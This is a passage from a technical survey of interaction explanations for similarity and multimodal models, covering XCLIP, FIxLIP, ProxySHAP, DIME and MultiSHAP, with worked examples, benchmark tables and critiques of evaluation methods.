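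The tables also depend on the layer at which they are computed. At the eleventh layer of the MPNet model, 38% of the entries were negative, but at the encoder's output 95% were positive, and the negative effect of "poorly" had disappeared. By that point each token's vector contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the effect of "poorly" may be mostly in its neighbours' vectors. A table computed at a late layer shows which positions matched, but those positions may no longer represent the words originally there.

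### From sentences to captions and images

The derivation doesn't require the two encoders to be the same. Moeller and colleagues, led by the same Lucas Möller under another spelling, replaced one with an image encoder to explain CLIP. Later comparisons call this version XCLIP. The baselines are a black image and a string of padding tokens, and the table has an entry for each pair of caption token and image patch. Moeller and colleagues left CLIP unmodified, so the table's sum is close to the score only if the black image and the padding score near zero with every input, including each other. They used the second-last layer and 50 points on each line.

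The bounding-box test that Moeller and colleagues used to compare their method with InteractionLIME also shows whether CLIP connects words with the right objects. They applied it to two models with the same architecture, one trained by OpenAI and one on the public LAION collection, before and after fine-tuning on captions from each dataset. The table gives the share of cases in which the top patch for a word lay inside the object's box:

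| Model | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79% | 83% | 72% | 79% |
| LAION | 63% | 83% | 52% | 62% |

Fine-tuning used only whole captions and images, never the boxes, so the models improved at locating objects without being trained to do so. For the OpenAI model on COCO, multiplying the final token and patch vectors, which needs no gradients, found the object in only 21% of cases, while an extension of class activation mapping found it in 55%. A low result can come from the explanation method or from CLIP itself, but the improvement after fine-tuning must come from CLIP, because the explanation method stayed the same.

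The results varied widely between objects. For the LAION model before fine-tuning, 92% of the positive credit for "sheep" fell inside the box on average, but only 7% for "snowboard". Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 cases per model in which this share was below 20%, and sorted them into five categories:

- scenes in which certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms or baseball fields
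- credit that spread slightly beyond the box
- objects that were partly hidden
- objects that the model confused with something else
- difficult or unusual scenes

The first category accounted for about half of the cases. A model can learn to match "baseball bat" with the whole field if captions rarely mention one without the other, and its training would not penalise this. Spreading slightly beyond the box is at most a minor failure.

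In pictures with two named objects, a word's credit for its own object was positive 97% of the time, and its credit for the other object was negative 66% of the time. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP penalises mismatches, but the negative credit may only mean that the word and the object are unrelated. CLIP's score is a cosine similarity, which also gives negative credit to unrelated features, as the dog and ball example showed.

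A second experiment is more convincing. Moeller and colleagues replaced the word for one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one, and the credit between the word in that position and the original object's box in the picture fell in 95% of cases. In a larger set with automatically generated captions, it fell in 74%. Because the picture and the rest of the caption stayed the same, the drop reflects the changed word.

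### When gradients are the better choice

In their survey, Opitz and colleagues divide explanations of text similarity into three families. One trains the encoder so that parts of its vector have a known meaning, for example separate sections for negation and for who did what. Another compares sets of token vectors, as ColBERT does, and shows which tokens matched. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP belong to the third, which attributes an existing model's score to its inputs. Opitz and colleagues recommend ColBERT for a quick view of the matching parts in search, BiLRP for an encoder that can't be changed, and the exact version of integrated Jacobians for users who need to know how accurate the explanation is.

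That last recommendation needs a qualification. Möller and colleagues call their credits "provably correct" because they add up to the score, but adding 0.3 to one entry and subtracting it from another would leave the total unchanged, so the sum doesn't check how the score is divided among the words. The small error at the ninth layer shows that the numerical integration worked, but the division still depends on the baseline and the path. Although BiLRP needs no baseline, its credits depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP can give different credits to two networks that produce identical outputs for every input.

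Gradients are not always faster than masks. Computing a Jacobian takes one backward run through the network for each component of the sentence vector. With 768 components, BiLRP needs 1,536 backward runs for two sentences, and integrated Jacobians with 50 points need 76,800, although a graphics processor can handle many runs at once and stopping at a late layer shortens each one. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of runs by projecting their image vectors to 100 components. By comparison, a bilinear surrogate for two 15-word sentences has 256 coefficients, which 16 masks per sentence can determine, and even ten times as many masks require only 320 encodings.

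The integrated Jacobians method takes less computation for a word table, which needs only the vectors u_p and w_q. These can be found by measuring how the sentence vector changes as each word moves away from its baseline. This takes one directional derivative per word and point, or 1,500 for the same two sentences. It also avoids storing the full Jacobians, which Opitz and colleagues describe as a serious memory problem for long texts.

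The choice between gradients and masks often depends on access to the model. Many companies offer their encoders only as an online service that returns vectors, so users can only use masks. With full access, a user can first compute the gradient table, then use masks to find the second differences of its strongest entries while keeping the rest of both sentences visible. If a large entry has a second difference near zero, another word may be supplying the same match, or the credit may come from blended inputs that don't resemble any real sentence.

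## Image and caption similarity: sampling masks on both sides

XCLIP needs a model's gradients and produces only the cross-input table. FIxLIP (faithful interaction explanations of language-image pre-training models), by Baniecki and colleagues, explains the same image-caption models using only masked inputs, and also assigns credit to single features and to pairs within one input. It estimates weighted Banzhaf interactions by regression. To get enough scores for the regression, it masks the picture and the caption separately, then scores every masked picture against every masked caption.

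### The score of a masked pair

FIxLIP puts all the picture's patches and all the caption's tokens into one game. If a mask keeps the set M, the value function is

$$v(M) = C\,\cos\bigl(f_I(\text{mask}(x_I, M)),\; f_T(\text{mask}(x_T, M))\bigr)$$

where x_I and x_T are the picture and the caption, and f_I and f_T are their encoders. The constant C, which the model learns in training, is about 100 for CLIP. A credit of 1 therefore stands for a change of about 0.01 in the cosine similarity.

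FIxLIP hides an image patch by setting it to zero after CLIP has standardised the colours, which amounts to filling it with an average colour. It hides a caption token by switching off attention to it, so the rest of the caption can't use it. It never hides the markers at the start and end of the caption. Baniecki and colleagues checked that the fully masked pair scores about the same for short and long captions, so explanations of different captions start from a similar baseline score.

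The surrogate is the full quadratic one. Its prediction for a mask is a constant plus the credits of all the features and pairs that the mask keeps:

$$\hat v(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

With n features in total, FIxLIP chooses the credits that minimise

$$\sum_{M} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{\,n-|M|}\,\bigl[v(M) - \hat v(M)\bigr]^2$$

The weight in front of the bracket is the probability of drawing the mask M if each feature is kept independently with probability p, so the explainer can draw masks this way and fit the credits by ordinary least squares. Drawing all masks equally often and weighting them afterwards would estimate the same credits, but most of the scores would have little effect on the fit. At p = 0.7, a mask that keeps 35 features gets about 4,800 times the weight of one that keeps 25.

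### Choosing how much to hide

Baniecki and colleagues tested values of p between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows what these mean for a picture of 49 patches and a caption of 12 tokens:

| p | Patches kept on average | Tokens kept on average | Chance that a three-token phrase stays whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 6 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 34 | 8 | 34% |

As with LIME, a higher p keeps the masked inputs closer to normal ones, but even at p = 0.7 they are far from the original pair. A mask that keeps all 61 features comes up about once in three billion draws, so the fit almost never includes the original pair's score, which it is meant to explain. The credits also need not add up to that score, because Banzhaf interactions don't satisfy efficiency.

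A test by Baniecki and colleagues supports the higher value of p. They fitted the credits at one p and used them to predict the order of scores on masks drawn at another. Credits fitted at 0.7 predicted the order of scores at 0.3 much better than credits fitted at 0.3 predicted it at 0.7.

The value of p also matters when a user wants an ordinary heat map. Adding feature i to a mask changes the surrogate's prediction by e_i plus e_ij for every feature j that is already there. Since each of those is there with probability p, the average change is

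$$e_i + p\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}$$

This is the feature's weighted Banzhaf value, and its sign can depend on p. Suppose the word "bird" lowers the score by 2 when everything else is hidden, perhaps because the picture mainly shows an elephant, but its matches with the patches that show a bird add 3 in total. Its value in the heat map is −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 at p = 0.5 and −2 + 0.7 × 3 = +0.1 at p = 0.7. The pair credits show both effects, while the heat map shows only their weighted sum.

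### A million scores from 2,000 encodings

FIxLIP keeps or removes each feature independently, so it can sample picture masks and caption masks separately. Pairing each of m masked pictures with each of m masked captions gives m² scores. With m = 1,000, that is a million scores from 2,000 encodings. Sampling a new pair of masks for each score would take two million encodings.

KernelSHAP's weights can't be split into one distribution for each input, although Baniecki and colleagues write that it is unknown whether they can. For the weights to split, each additional kept feature would have to multiply a mask's weight by the same factor, as p/(1 − p) does here. KernelSHAP's weights fall and then rise again as the mask keeps more features. An explainer could still sample the two sides separately and correct the weights afterwards, though the estimates would be noisier.

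The million scores are not independent, since each masked picture appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound on how much this matters. For any fixed set of credits, let V be the variance of the squared error on one random mask. If the explainer draws m_I picture masks and m_T caption masks, the variance of the average squared error lies between

$$\frac{V}{m_I\,m_T} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_I + m_T}{m_I\,m_T}\,V$$

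With 1,000 masks on each side, these limits are V/1,000,000 and V/500. In the worst case, the million scores would give only as much precision as 500 independent ones.

The true worst case is half as bad. V is the sum of one part from the picture's mask, one from the caption's mask, and one from their combination. Averaging over all the scores divides the first two parts by 1,000 and the third by 1,000,000, so the result can't exceed V/1,000. How close it comes to that limit depends on the model. If some masked pictures are hard to predict with any caption, extra masked captions help little, and the explainer needs more masked pictures.

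In a timing test on SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder for images and captions, sampling image masks and caption masks separately made scoring more than 20 times faster. The whole explanation was only about five times faster, because drawing the masks and solving the regression, which Baniecki and colleagues had not optimised, took as long as before.

The number of scores also depends on how the explainer divides its masks between the inputs. FIxLIP draws fewer masks for a short caption than for a picture with many patches. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 calls to CLIP gave about 279,000 scores on average for a version that divides the picture into 49 patches, and 26,000 for one that uses 196.

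### Too many pairs

In the earlier example with 196 patches and 30 tokens, 19,110 of the 25,425 pairs join two patches. By the counting argument given for LIME, separating the effects of these pairs takes at least 19,307 different masked pictures, however many captions the explainer uses.

FIxLIP can reduce the number of pairs in two ways. The first is the screening described for LIME, which fits only pairs among the 72 features with the largest first-order credits and can miss matches that cancel out. For this input, it would keep 10 tokens and 62 patches, which form 2,556 pairs, 620 of them cross-input. The second way is to fit only the 5,880 cross-input pairs.

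Thies and colleagues instead replace the quadratic surrogate with ProxySHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the scores from the masks. An exact formula gives the interactions in these trees. Each leaf applies only to masks that keep certain features and hide certain others. Suppose a leaf adds 1 to the prediction if the mask keeps "dog" and the dog patch and hides the grass. The leaf then contributes 0.5 to the Banzhaf interaction of "dog" and the dog patch at p = 0.5, because the grass is hidden in half of the masks. Two features that never occur on the same path through a tree get no interaction, so training also selects the relevant pairs.

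Thies and colleagues compared the two on 200 image-caption pairs with 60 to 72 features each. At budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 CLIP calls, the trees did better than FIxLIP's regression on the insertion and deletion test described below. This is unsurprising at the lower end, since 72 features have more pairs than 1,000 scores can determine. ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors with a sampling estimate, but here the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

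### Three tests for explanations with pairs

Baniecki and colleagues compared FIxLIP with XCLIP and with methods that produce ordinary heat maps. Most existing tests are designed for explanations that give one number per feature, so the researchers devised versions that also work for pairs of features.

The simplest test draws 1,000 masks for each of 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO and compares the order of the model's scores with the order the explanation predicts. The rank correlation was around 0.5 for the competing methods. FIxLIP did best when the test masks had the same p as the masks used to fit it. This mainly confirms that the regression worked, because FIxLIP chooses its credits to predict these scores.

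The insertion and deletion test asks whether an explanation can find sets of features with high and low scores. For every size k, one searches for the k features with the highest predicted score and the k features with the lowest, and the model then scores both sets. The result is the gap between the two, added up over all sizes:

$$\sum_k \bigl[v(M_{\max,k}) - v(M_{\min,k})\bigr]$$

For a heat map, the best set of size k is the k features with the highest scores. With scores for pairs of features, the best set of eight may not contain the best set of seven, and trying every set would take too long, so Baniecki and colleagues search greedily.

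FIxLIP did better than XCLIP and the heat maps on this test. It found sets that scored lower than the fully masked pair. In one example, which shows a man and a child smiling in a restaurant, FIxLIP kept the words for both people but hid their faces, so the remaining caption described people the picture no longer showed. As expected, credits fitted at p = 0.7 did best while less than half of the input was missing, and credits fitted at p = 0.3 did best after that.

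The pointing test uses pictures whose correct matches are known in advance. Baniecki and colleagues put four ImageNet photographs into a 2 × 2 grid, for example a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor, and the caption names one to four of these objects. Credit between an object's word and a patch is correct if it is positive inside that object's photograph or negative outside it. The test measures the share of all cross-input credit, by absolute value, that is correct. The table gives averages over 500 pictures for the CLIP model with 49 patches. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method for heat maps, and the top row is a calculated limit.

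| Explanation | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible heat map without negative credits | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
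| FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The limit in the top row follows from the scoring rule. A heat map gives each patch the same credit for every word. If the caption names four objects, a positive credit on a husky patch is right for "husky" and wrong for the other three words, so only a quarter of the credit can be correct. Heat maps therefore score low because one number per patch can't show which word the patch goes with, and the low scores don't measure their quality. Shapley values exceed the limit only because some of them are negative, and a negative credit on a patch is right for three of the four words.

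Baniecki and colleagues say that a random explanation scores 0.25, which holds if its credits are all positive. With random signs, half of the credit would be correct on average, so 0.5 is the fairer comparison for XCLIP and FIxLIP, which both still score well above it.

The version of FIxLIP with Shapley weights had to sample both masks jointly. It used 131,000 scores, while the Banzhaf versions used up to 2.1 million in about the same time. It still did at least as well on this test, so the extra scores brought little benefit here.

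### Why XCLIP wins one test and loses another

With four objects, XCLIP assigns 92% of its credit correctly, compared with 81% to 86% for FIxLIP, but it does poorly on insertion and deletion tests. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because XCLIP leaves out single features and pairs of features within the same input.

XCLIP leaves out the individual effects of words and patches by design. Moeller and colleagues start from the second difference of the whole inputs, which removes these effects before XCLIP divides the rest among the pairs. If a word lowers the score whatever the picture shows, deleting it would raise the score, but the cross-input table would not show this.

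The missing patch pairs matter when two patches show the same thing. Suppose two patches both show a dog, and either one is enough for a match of 1 with the word "dog". At p = 0.5, FIxLIP gives each patch a credit of 0.25 and a match of 0.5 with the word, and gives the two patches a joint credit of −0.5. Once the word and one of the patches are in the set, the prediction for adding the other patch is

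$$0.25 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.25$$

The true gain is 0, but the cross-input match alone would predict 0.5. A search that uses only these matches is therefore more likely to pick the duplicate when another object would have raised the score.

The pointing test can't detect any of this because it checks only the sign and position of cross-input credits. Multiplying every credit by ten, or adding any number to the single-feature credits, wouldn't change the result. The test suits a method that specialises in cross-input pairs. It also counts negative credits between unrelated features as correct, although cosine similarity produces these even when the model has detected no contradiction.

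XCLIP's poor result may have another cause besides the omitted terms. FIxLIP learns from masked inputs, which are also what the insertion and deletion test scores, while XCLIP relies on gradients. XCLIP might therefore do worse even if it had all the terms. Running the test with only FIxLIP's cross-input credits would help separate the two causes. If FIxLIP then fell to XCLIP's level, the missing terms would explain the difference, but the published results don't include this comparison.

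Baniecki and colleagues designed all three tests, and two of them reward what FIxLIP is built to optimize, although they did publish the one on which a competing method does best. For the tests on MS COCO, they chose the 1,000 pairs that the model scored as most similar, so the results provide little evidence about captions that fit badly. On the larger CLIP model, XCLIP's code ran out of memory for captions of more than 24 tokens, and they left XCLIP out of the insertion and deletion test for that model.

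Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, later found a quicker way to do well on the pointing test. They take an existing heat-map method and run it on the picture with every possible subset of the caption's words. A word's credit for a patch is the Shapley value of its effect on that patch's brightness in the heat map. Four words need only 16 heat maps. The table shows the results with four objects, where the heat map comes from the model's attention weights:

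| Explanation | CLIP, 196 patches | MetaCLIP-2, a larger and newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heat map | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Word credits for the same heat map | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The ordinary heat map scores exactly 0.25, as the limit predicts, while the word credits derived from it match or beat both pair methods. These credits add up to the heat map rather than to the similarity score, so if the heat map misrepresents the model, they will too. They are a fast and accurate way to find which patches go with a word, but FIxLIP is better for predicting what the model will do when parts of the input are missing.

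### Differences between models, and matches with printed text

Baniecki and colleagues also used the pointing test to compare models. With FIxLIP and four objects, SigLIP-2 scored 0.89 and CLIP scored 0.85 for models of similar size, and the gap was similar at the next size up. SigLIP-2 may connect words with objects more reliably, or a quadratic surrogate may fit it better. Measuring the surrogate's error on each model would show which explanation is right.

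Individual explanations can reveal odd matches between a caption and an image. In one example, the pair given the most credit was the caption token "doll" and an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". A heat map could have shown that both were important, but not that the model had linked them.

### Grouping words in medical captions

Caption models often split rare words into pieces, which is a particular problem in medicine. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, may split "saddle embolus", a blood clot at a fork in the lung's main artery, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP then gives each piece its own credits, and many of its masks keep "sad" without "dle".

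Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, treat groups of pieces as single features. Their most ambitious version parses the caption's grammar and joins each word to the words that modify it, so that a mask hides or keeps the whole group. For "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", the grouped explanation puts most of the credit on "saddle embolus", while the ungrouped one spreads credit over fragments and emphasises "angiogram".

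The tests used radiology images with short captions (fewer than ten words) and long captions (more than 30). On short captions, grouping by grammar gave an average insertion and deletion result of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for ungrouped pieces. That difference is small compared with the variation between captions (standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34). On long captions, the ungrouped pieces did slightly better.

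Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the ungrouped version does better on long captions because it tracks the model's attention to background noise. But if that noise affects the score, a faithful explanation should include it. Grouping makes an explanation easier to read but loses some accuracy, because a large group hides which of its words mattered.

Rymarski and colleagues put more weight on adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. On long captions, it was much higher for groups than for pieces, and for two captions the ungrouped fit fell below zero. The size of this drop is puzzling. The ungrouped version has a little over 70 features, so it has roughly 2,500 slopes and pair terms. With the 50,000 scores they collected, the penalty would increase the unexplained share of the variance by only about 5%. The larger drop suggests that they calculated adjusted R² on far fewer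 masks. The comparison also favours groups because each version predicts scores for its own masks, and a game with 15 features is easier to predict than one with 70.

The explanations revealed weaknesses in BiomedCLIP. When Rymarski and colleagues turned one scan upside down, its similarity to the caption fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the credit moved from the organ to numbers printed on the image. In another image, the word "nodule" was linked more strongly to an arrow pointing at the nodule than to the nodule itself. They conclude that the model often relies on such annotations. Erasing the arrow and scoring the image again would test this directly, like the experiment that added a logo to pictures of trucks.

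The quality of the groups depends on the grammar program. In the same caption, the program put "breast" and "nodule" in separate groups, so the explanation couldn't show whether the model checked for a nodule in the correct breast.

### Pair credits as a training signal

Pair credits can also help to train a dual encoder. *Beyond Global Alignment* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a system that searches recordings of human movement, stored as sequences of skeleton positions, with text queries such as "a man walks forward then stops". The usual training only teaches the model to give a whole recording and its description similar vectors. Chen and colleagues also want it to connect single words with the movement of particular joints.

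They measure these connections with the Shapley-Taylor index, which they estimate by adding words and joints in random order. This index gives most weight to heavily masked inputs. With 100 features, about half of the second differences are taken with fewer than 30 other features present. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a match stands out most when little else has raised the score.

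Estimating the credits for every training example would take too long, so a small additional network learns to predict them. For each joint, the credits of all the words are converted into shares that add up to 1, and the same is done for each word across the joints. The training loss includes the difference between the predicted and estimated shares. These shares depend only on the differences between credits, so adding 5 to every credit would leave them unchanged. The efficiency of the Shapley-Taylor index therefore does not affect this step.

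Chen and colleagues varied the weight of this part of the loss. The table shows how often the correct recording was among the top ten results for a description, and its median rank, on two datasets:

| Training | HumanML3D, in top ten | HumanML3D, median rank | KIT-ML, in top ten | KIT-ML, median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 43.4% | 14 | 54.1% | 8 |
| No credit loss | 39.1% | 18 | 51.2% | 10 |
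| Weight 1 | 48.2% | 10 | 57.9% | 7 |
| Weight 2 | 45.5% | 17 | 55.8% | 10.5 |
| Weight 3 | 39.9% | 18 | 52.2% | 9.5 |

The system outperforms the best earlier method with the credit loss but does worse than that method without it. The gain also depends on the weight and almost disappears when the weight is 3. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

The experiment doesn't show that Shapley-Taylor credits are necessary. A simpler loss that rewards similar vectors for matching words and joints might help as much, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The credits also reflect the model's matches at that point in training, and those matches may be wrong. If the model has learned to connect "waves" with the legs, the estimated credits will reflect that mistake, and only the rest of the loss can correct it. Chen and colleagues report that the finished model still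 works best on common poses and struggles with rare or complex movements.

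## Questions about images: models that process both inputs together

A visual question answering model receives a picture and a question, such as "What is the table made of?", and chooses an answer. Most of these models are fused, so they must be run in full for each combination of a masked question and a masked picture, and they can't use the sampling that reduces computation for dual encoders.

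The model also gives every possible answer its own score. Explainers usually pick one answer and use its logit, the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. This can mislead. Suppose hiding a region lowers the logit of "no" from 2 to 1 and the logit of "yes" from 0 to −3. The logit of "no" has fallen, but its probability has risen. Log-odds, which compare one answer with all the others, avoid this problem.

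### What each input contributes alone

A model can often guess an answer from the question or the picture alone. Hessel and Lee (2020) introduced EMAP in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* to measure how much a model gains by combining the two. EMAP runs the model on every pairing of N questions with N pictures, including mismatched ones. It then replaces each pair's score with the question's average score over all pictures, plus the picture's average over all questions, minus the overall average. This gives the smallest squared error of any approximation that adds a question part to a picture part.

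On VQA 2.0, a dataset balanced so that questions need the picture, using EMAP to remove interactions between image and text lowered the accuracy of the fused model LXMERT from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%. On seven other tasks, mostly about social media posts, removing interactions often made little difference, even for models designed to use them.

DIME keeps the part that EMAP removes. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, write the score for question x and picture y as

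$$M(x,y) = g_1(x) + g_2(y) + g_{12}(x,y)$$

where g₁₂, the interaction, averages to zero over all questions and over all pictures. Suppose the sample has two questions and two pictures, and the logits of "glass" are:

| Question | Glass table and glass bottle | Wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the table made of?" | 8 | 2 |
| "Where is the cat?" | 2 | 0 |

The scores average 5 for the first question, 5 for the first picture, and 3 across all four pairs. For that question and picture together, the inputs' separate contributions add up to 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. The pair's actual score is 8, so the interaction is 8 − 7 = 1.

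The second difference is 8 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 4, four times DIME's interaction, because DIME's averages include the pair being explained. In general, DIME's interaction is (1 − 1/N)² times the average second difference against the other questions and pictures in the sample. This factor is 0.25 for N = 2 and 0.98 for N = 100. DIME's baseline is therefore the sample of real questions and pictures, so the result depends on which ones it contains. If every picture showed the same glass table, the interaction would be zero.

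### Running LIME on each part

DIME applies LIME to each part of the score, the inputs' separate contributions and their interaction, masking one input at a time. Each part therefore gets one list of credits for the question and one for the picture. When LXMERT answered "glass" to the question about the table, ordinary LIME highlighted parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME attributed the picture's separate contribution to the bottle, a wine glass and the table, and the interaction only to the table.

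DIME's extra detail takes many model runs because each masked picture has to be scored with all N questions. With 1,000 masks and N = 100, DIME needs 100,000 runs, plus 10,000 for the unmasked pairings.

DIME still doesn't show which word the model paired with which region. If unrelated questions and pictures score zero, the interaction is proportional to the score. DIME would then give the same credits to the three models in the dog and ball example, as ordinary LIME does when it keeps one input whole.

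Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on a small network that classified pairs of vectors by the sign of the sum of their elements plus their dot product. DIME's credits correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with the correct ones, for both the separate contributions and the interaction. Ordinary LIME mixed the two, and its credits correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 with each.

In another test, they changed the question, and the explanation of the picture's separate contribution stayed almost the same. g₂ doesn't depend on the question, so this result follows from the decomposition and mainly confirms that the code works.

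Five people also judged whether LXMERT's answers to 52 questions came from the text, the picture, their interaction or a mixture. Their average confidence rose from 2.2 out of 5 with LIME to 3.8 with DIME, and they agreed with each other more. But everyone saw LIME first, and DIME's output is already divided into these categories. Agreement also doesn't show the judgements were right.

In a further study, annotators used DIME to check whether LXMERT had found the parts of the picture needed for an answer. Lyu and colleagues report that the model fully found them in 69 of 118 cases, but the three categories in their table add up to 138, so the true share could be 58% or 50%.

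### MultiSHAP's table of patches and words

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) uses the Shapley interaction index to assign a credit to each pair of one image patch and one word, so the explanation shows which word went with which region. For question answering, it explains the logit of one answer. It hides a patch by setting it to zero and a word by replacing it with a mask token.

The estimation procedure works as follows:

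1. Draw a random set of features to keep.
2. For every patch and word that are both hidden, compute the second difference from adding them.
3. Repeat this for K random sets, and average each pair's second differences.

The published algorithm draws every set with equal probability, so it keeps each feature half the time. The average then estimates the Banzhaf interaction, not the Shapley interaction index. With 49 patches and 10 words, each pair leaves 57 other features. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to each number of kept features, from 0 to 57, whereas about 95% of the algorithm's masks keep between 21 and 36. The two indices agree when no more than three features interact, but they can differ greatly when larger groups do.

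Wang and Wang also write that they stratify the sampling by size, but their algorithm doesn't include this step. Drawing sets of each size equally often wouldn't restore the Shapley weights either. Large sets rarely leave both features of a pair hidden, so heavily masked inputs would count too much. The explainer would have to draw the set separately for each pair or correct the weights afterwards.

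A quarter of the pairs are hidden in a typical set, so K = 128 gives each pair about 32 second differences. With 49 patches and 10 words, this takes about 19,600 runs if the explainer reuses scores, and 47,000 if it follows the algorithm literally. Wang and Wang report 70 seconds per question on a laptop for ViLT, a small fused model. Since the algorithm estimates Banzhaf interactions, one could instead fit a quadratic surrogate to uniformly drawn masks. This surrogate has 1,771 coefficients, and every score helps estimate many of them.

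### The synergy ratio

Wang and Wang call positive credits synergy and negative credits suppression. They summarise a table with the synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive credits divided by the sum of the absolute values of all credits. A ratio above 0.5 means that synergy dominates.

Random error pulls this ratio towards 0.5. Suppose 20 of 490 pairs have a true credit of 1 and the rest have 0, so the true ratio is 1. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 470 pairs with zero credit add about 37.5 to both the positive and negative sums. The ratio becomes 57.5/95 ≈ 0.61. Wang and Wang's averages over whole datasets are between 0.52 and 0.56, so they may be of little use for understanding the models.

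In two of the ten examples in their results, the stated total also doesn't match the sum of its parts. For a wrong diagnosis, the synergy of 23.36 and suppression of 27.41 add up to 50.77, but the stated total is 67.78. For a question about fruit, the parts add up to 53.08 and the stated total is 67.65. The printed ratios match the sums of the parts, so the stated totals are probably wrong.

Wang and Wang compared patients with three genetic syndromes and found that the average ratio was highest (0.61) for the syndrome with the most distinctive facial features and lowest (0.54) for the one with the least distinctive. They take this as support for the measure. Three groups are too few to establish a trend, and the groups may differ in other ways.

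### Conflict, redundancy and the two dogs

A negative pair credit can mean that two features conflict or that they provide the same evidence. The table shows four possible cases for a word and a region. Its last column gives a redundancy score, described below.

| Case | Neither kept | Word only | Region only | Both | Second difference | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
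| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Conflict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Region has no effect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second difference is −1 both in the redundancy case, where either feature is enough, and in the conflict case, where the region cancels the word's effect, so the four scores are needed to tell them apart.

Wang and Wang offer a third reading, in which suppression helps a model by filtering out misleading evidence. Their example is a picture of one white dog and one brown dog, with the question "Are both dogs white?" The model correctly answered "no". The brown dog had positive credits and the white dog had negative ones. Wang and Wang interpret this as the model reducing the influence of evidence for "yes".

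But the credits explain the score of "no". If the white dog's negative credit reflects a conflict, then the word "white" and the white dog together lowered the score of "no", the correct answer. Suppose the log-odds of "no" are the sum of −1 for "white" with the white dog and +2 for "white" with the brown dog. The full score is 1, and hiding the white dog raises it to 2. The white dog counted as evidence for "yes", but the brown dog was stronger evidence for "no". If the model had filtered out the white dog, the white dog's credit would be close to zero.

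Hiding the white dog in the real picture would test this. If the score for "no" rises, the white dog was counting against that answer. If the score falls, the dog supported the answer overall, and the negative pair credits may reflect redundancy.

Wang and Wang's wider classification has a similar weakness. Its four categories are helpful synergy, harmful synergy, helpful suppression and harmful suppression. Every answer, right or wrong, fits one of these whatever its synergy ratio, so no result could contradict the classification.

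### Measuring redundancy directly

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, point out that a negative or zero interaction can't distinguish redundancy from conflict, and propose a separate score for redundancy. For a given mask of the other features, let g_u and g_v be the gains from adding each feature alone, g_uv the gain from adding both, and g_max the larger of g_u and g_v. The score is

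$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } \max(0,\ \min(g_{uv},\, g_{max}))}{1 + \text{mean of } |g_{uv} - g_{max}|}$$

with both means taken over random masks. R is high if the best single feature gains a lot and adding the other changes little. In the table above, it correctly gives 1 for redundancy and 0 for conflict.

However, the formula also gives 1 when the region has no effect. Kim and colleagues define redundancy as either feature being nearly enough on its own, but the formula requires only one of them to be useful. Replacing g_max in the numerator with the smaller of the two gains would fix this case. The 1 in the denominator also makes the ranking of pairs depend on the units of the score.

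Kim and colleagues apply the score inside their own model, which has separate subnetworks for unique, synergistic and redundant evidence. They compared hiding the highest-scoring pairs with hiding random pairs from the same pool of important features. When predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries, the model had an F1 score of 0.679 without masking. Hiding the most redundant pairs lowered it to 0.593, compared with 0.614 for random pairs. Hiding the most synergistic pairs lowered it to 0.560, compared with 0.570 for random pairs. On a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, hiding synergistic pairs lowered accuracy no more than hiding random ones.

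As in image search, hiding a pair of features also removes each feature's own effect, so a larger drop in the score doesn't prove that the two interact. Second differences would test for interaction directly.

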